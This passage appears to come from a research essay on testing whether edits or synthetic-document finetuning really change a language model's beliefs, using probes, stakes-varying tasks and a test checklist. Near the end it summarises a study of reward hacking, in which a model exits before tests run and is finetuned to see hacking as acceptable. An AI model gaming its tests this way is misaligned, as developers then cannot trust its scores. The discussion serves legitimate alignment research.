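The edits therefore left facts about other people unchanged, but they almost never changed the facts that should have changed as a result. The model also often failed to accept the edited sentence when "is true" was added to the end. It had broken basic rules of probability before the edits too, so not all of its incoherence came from editing. Hase and colleagues point out that a larger model might do better. Still, an edit that changes one sentence but nothing that depends on it looks more like a change in what the model says than in what it believes.

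This test measures only outputs, so an edit that leaves every output the same can't pass it. Someone who claims that such an edit changed a belief could use a probe to look for the same pattern inside the model. If the probe now classifies "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" as false, its reading for "The Eiffel Tower is in France" should usually change too, while its reading for "The Louvre is in Paris" should not. If only the first reading changes, there is little reason to think the model has changed its belief about the tower's location.

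### Belief and acceptance

People sometimes act on a claim without believing it. Someone planning a garden party might assume it will rain and hire a tent, while thinking that the day will probably be dry. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen called this acceptance. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) explains that accepting a claim in Cohen's sense means adopting a policy of treating it as a premise, without judging it to be true. We can do this at will and for practical reasons. For example, scientists still use Newtonian mechanics where it is accurate enough, although they know it is not strictly true.

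An edit might get a model to accept a claim, meaning treat it as a premise, without believing it. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that current probes can't distinguish acceptance from belief. Like belief, acceptance guides what a system does, can occur across many subjects, and has to be fairly coherent, so an accepted claim could meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standards.

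Friedman and Duede say that philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by changing the circumstances. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same from one practical setting to another, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. If the tent cost ten times as much, the host might stop taking rain for granted without changing their estimate of the chance of rain.

An editor could test this with the cake claim by asking the model for an oven setting, first for someone baking one cake at home and then for a factory about to bake 10,000. Separately, the editor could show the model an oven manual that recommends 350°F. If the model believes the claim, the manual should lower its confidence, but the number of cakes should not.

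The model's decisions alone could mislead, because a believer who is less than certain also becomes more careful as the stakes rise. A model that is 90% sure of the claim should act on it if acting requires more than 80% confidence, but not if it requires more than 95%, even though its belief is the same in both cases. The editor should therefore estimate the degree of belief behind the decisions, as Smolin and Wilder did, and check whether that estimate changes with the stakes.

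Some researchers prefer to drop the distinction between believing a claim and acting as though it were true. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes a definition by Ward and colleagues, on which an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim is true, and would act differently if it observed that the claim is false. Researchers can test this by changing what the agent observes. The definition is useful for studying deception, where the main concern is what the victim will act on. But if a host hires a tent in case it rains, the definition implies that, for that decision, the host believes it will rain.

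### The case for varied behavioural tests

Friedman and Duede conclude that research should start from behaviour in many settings. Researchers could vary a model's instructions, the kind of request, the tools it can use, and how much of the conversation it can see. They should also use severe tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false. Asking a finetuned model to repeat the claim it was trained on isn't a severe test, since it could easily do so without believing the claim.

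Friedman and Duede take an example from neuroscience. Researchers had studied how certain electric fish respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that prey produce much narrower signals. When they applied signals like these, they found a whole mechanism for processing them. A probe tested only on plain statements could miss something in the same way. For example, a model might place the Eiffel Tower in Paris when answering a quiz and in Rome when planning a trip.

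Varied tests can also show whether an edit had the specific effects that a belief should have. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes models trained to hold positive or negative beliefs about themselves. In most comparisons, models trained to see themselves as worthless expressed needs of their own 12.5 to 15.3 percentage points less often than models trained to see themselves as worthy. For other pairs of negative and positive beliefs, the difference was only 3.9 to 7.9 points. Models trained to believe that they were incapable said "I don't know" more often, although they knew no less. Other measures, such as confidence, depended on whether a belief was positive or negative but not on which belief it was, so they were weaker evidence of any particular belief.

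### The reply from those who start with internals

Herrmann and Levinstein start with internals because the usual ways of finding out what people believe work badly on language models. An economist can pay people for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive the money and may not care about it. Researchers can, though, read and change every number inside a model and restart it in exactly the same state. Friedman and Duede quote a similar argument by Goldstein and Levinstein, who say behavioural evidence about these models is limited but "we have perfect internal access to LLMs".

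The claim about limited behaviour is less convincing than it was in 2024. As Friedman and Duede point out, models can now search the web, write code and send emails, which gives researchers much more to observe.

A better reply is that researchers can also take internal readings in varied settings. They could record a truth probe's reading for the cake claim with the small order, with the large order, and after the model has read the oven manual. Friedman and Duede say that designing data that lets probes make such fine distinctions is a research task in itself. This is a good criticism of existing probes, but it doesn't show that examining a model's internals can't help.

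Role-play provides some evidence that it can. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, finetuned Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures and types of people from the past. The models nearly always claimed the right identity. The researchers then used a truth probe to test false claims that the character would have believed, such as the view in Darwin's time that light travels through an aether. They scaled the probe's readings so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

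| Training | Change in probe reading | Claims defended when challenged | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of the character's answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| A more thorough method of character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |

After the simpler training, the model treated these claims as part of the role but rarely stood by them, and the probe still placed them closer to falsehoods than to truths. This looks more like acceptance than belief. The model was also more likely to defend claims with higher probe readings, though the correlation was weak (0.21).

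Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that probes and behaviour can each mislead alone but are more informative together. That seems right. The probe added evidence about acceptance that the character's answers alone didn't provide, but researchers had more reason to trust the probe only after a behavioural test in which someone challenged the model.

### Whether belief requires resemblance to ordinary knowledge

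Slocum and colleagues measure belief depth by generality, robustness, and how closely the model's internal representation of a claim resembles those of its ordinary knowledge. They say the last measure can provide deeper evidence because a model might learn to act as if a claim were true without believing it, and we might then expect the model to represent that claim differently from the facts it knows. They treat resemblance as evidence of belief, but someone could go further and say it is part of what belief is.

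The argument for the stronger view starts from the premise that if a language model believes anything, it believes the ordinary facts it learned in training. If the model stores and uses all those facts through one mechanism, we could define its beliefs as whatever depends on that mechanism, much as we define gold by its atomic structure rather than its colour. An implanted claim that produced the same answers through a different mechanism would then not count as a belief, just as fool's gold does not count as gold.

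One problem with this argument is that ordinary knowledge may not depend on a single mechanism. Truth directions for arithmetic emerge in later layers than those for simple facts, and Herrmann and Levinstein cite evidence that even closely related kinds of statement can have different truth directions. People also remember things in different ways. Someone who has to recite a rhyme to recall how many days April has still believes that it has 30.

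A probe can detect differences that may be irrelevant to belief, such as the surprised tone of the synthetic documents. If no later step in the model responds to the tone, it is hard to see why it would stop the model from believing the claim. But Slocum and colleagues worry that a more capable model that knew about synthetic documents could use such signs to infer that a claim was planted. The difference would then affect what the model was disposed to conclude, so even a dispositionalist would have reason to care about it.

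The most plausible version of the stronger view requires the implanted claim to play a role like that of ordinary facts, which means that later parts of the model combine it with other information and act on it in the same way. Most representationalists could accept this requirement, which is close to Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use. Similar directions or probe readings are then evidence that the claim plays this role. The evidence is good if researchers have shown that the model relies on what the probe detects, and weak otherwise.

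### Five edits compared

The table applies these criteria to five kinds of edit. In the first four, the model's present outputs stay the same.

| Edit | What the criteria show | Where the accounts of belief agree | Where they split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated coordinates | A rotated probe gives all the old readings, and the model uses the information as before | No belief has changed | Some historical theories of content could disagree |
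| An unused direction flipped | The probe's reading changes, but the model never used that direction | No belief has changed | Hardly at all, if no layer or task uses the direction |
| One of two redundant copies removed | The remaining copy still meets the standards | The model keeps the belief | Representationalists add that it has lost one of two vehicles |
| A change that shows only under further training | Every present behavioural test gives the old result | The model responds to prompts as before | Whether a model's response to training is part of what it believes |
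| A plausible fact implanted by finetuning | The model uses the claim, defends it, and usually represents it as true | The model has many of the dispositions that go with belief | Whether belief also requires conscious experience or a particular internal role |

The clearest disagreement is over further training. Herrmann and Levinstein are reluctant to require that a model's beliefs stay consistent while its weights are changing. For a dispositionalist, the answer again depends on whether training is more like learning or like surgery. A functional-role theorist must similarly decide whether a state's role includes its effects on what the model learns next.

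Further training can also cast doubt on an implant that has passed other tests. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring, for example by writing a program that exits before any tests can run. Models that learn to do this can become misaligned more broadly, but this is much less likely if their instructions during training describe the hacking as acceptable.

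Jose and Stastny tried to produce the same effect in advance. They finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find and fix flaws. The model seemed to accept this. It described reward hacking favourably, applied the idea in related tasks, maintained it in debate, and judged its own hacks more favourably.

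Jose and Stastny then trained the model on coding problems that it could solve only by cheating. If it had believed that reward hacking was harmless, learning to do it should not have made the model worse in other ways. But across four training runs, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that hadn't seen the documents. When they instead used documents to link reward hacking with particular ethical views, later training brought out those views. They suggest that the documents can create a new association more easily than override an old one.

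The documents had already made the model behave worse on one test, so this isn't a pure case of a difference that shows only under further training. The claim was also partly about what is acceptable, so the result may not carry over to claims about cakes or concrete. The model could also have believed the claim while keeping an older association that conflicted with it. Still, an editor who expects an implanted belief to shape what a model learns next needs to test that directly.

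### Tests to run before claiming a changed belief

An editor should run the tests in roughly this order, because a failure early on makes later results hard to interpret.

1. Before the edit, write down the claim, what should follow from it, what should stay the same, and how large a difference would count as a change.
2. Test the unedited model on all of these. If it contradicts itself about the claim, it may have no settled belief to change.
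3. After the edit, fit a new probe to facts that the edit left alone, and check it on negations, paraphrases and other subjects. If the new probe gives the old reading for the claim, a flipped reading from the old probe is not evidence of a changed belief.
4. Find out whether the model uses what the probe detects. Intervene on it, compare the effect with that of random directions and of the whole activation, and look for other copies and backup routes. If the model never uses it, report a change to an internal pattern and go no further.
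5. Give the model tasks that depend on the claim without mentioning it. Include unrelated facts, and false claims that the edit never touched, to check for damage and general credulity.
6. Vary the stakes, the evidence and the model's role one at a time, and record both its answers and the probe's readings. If its confidence in the claim depends on the stakes but not on the evidence, the model may only be accepting the claim.
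7. If the change is meant to last or to shape later learning, give copies of the edited and unedited models the same further training and compare them.
8. If the results still point in different directions, report each of them and say which account of belief the conclusion depends on.
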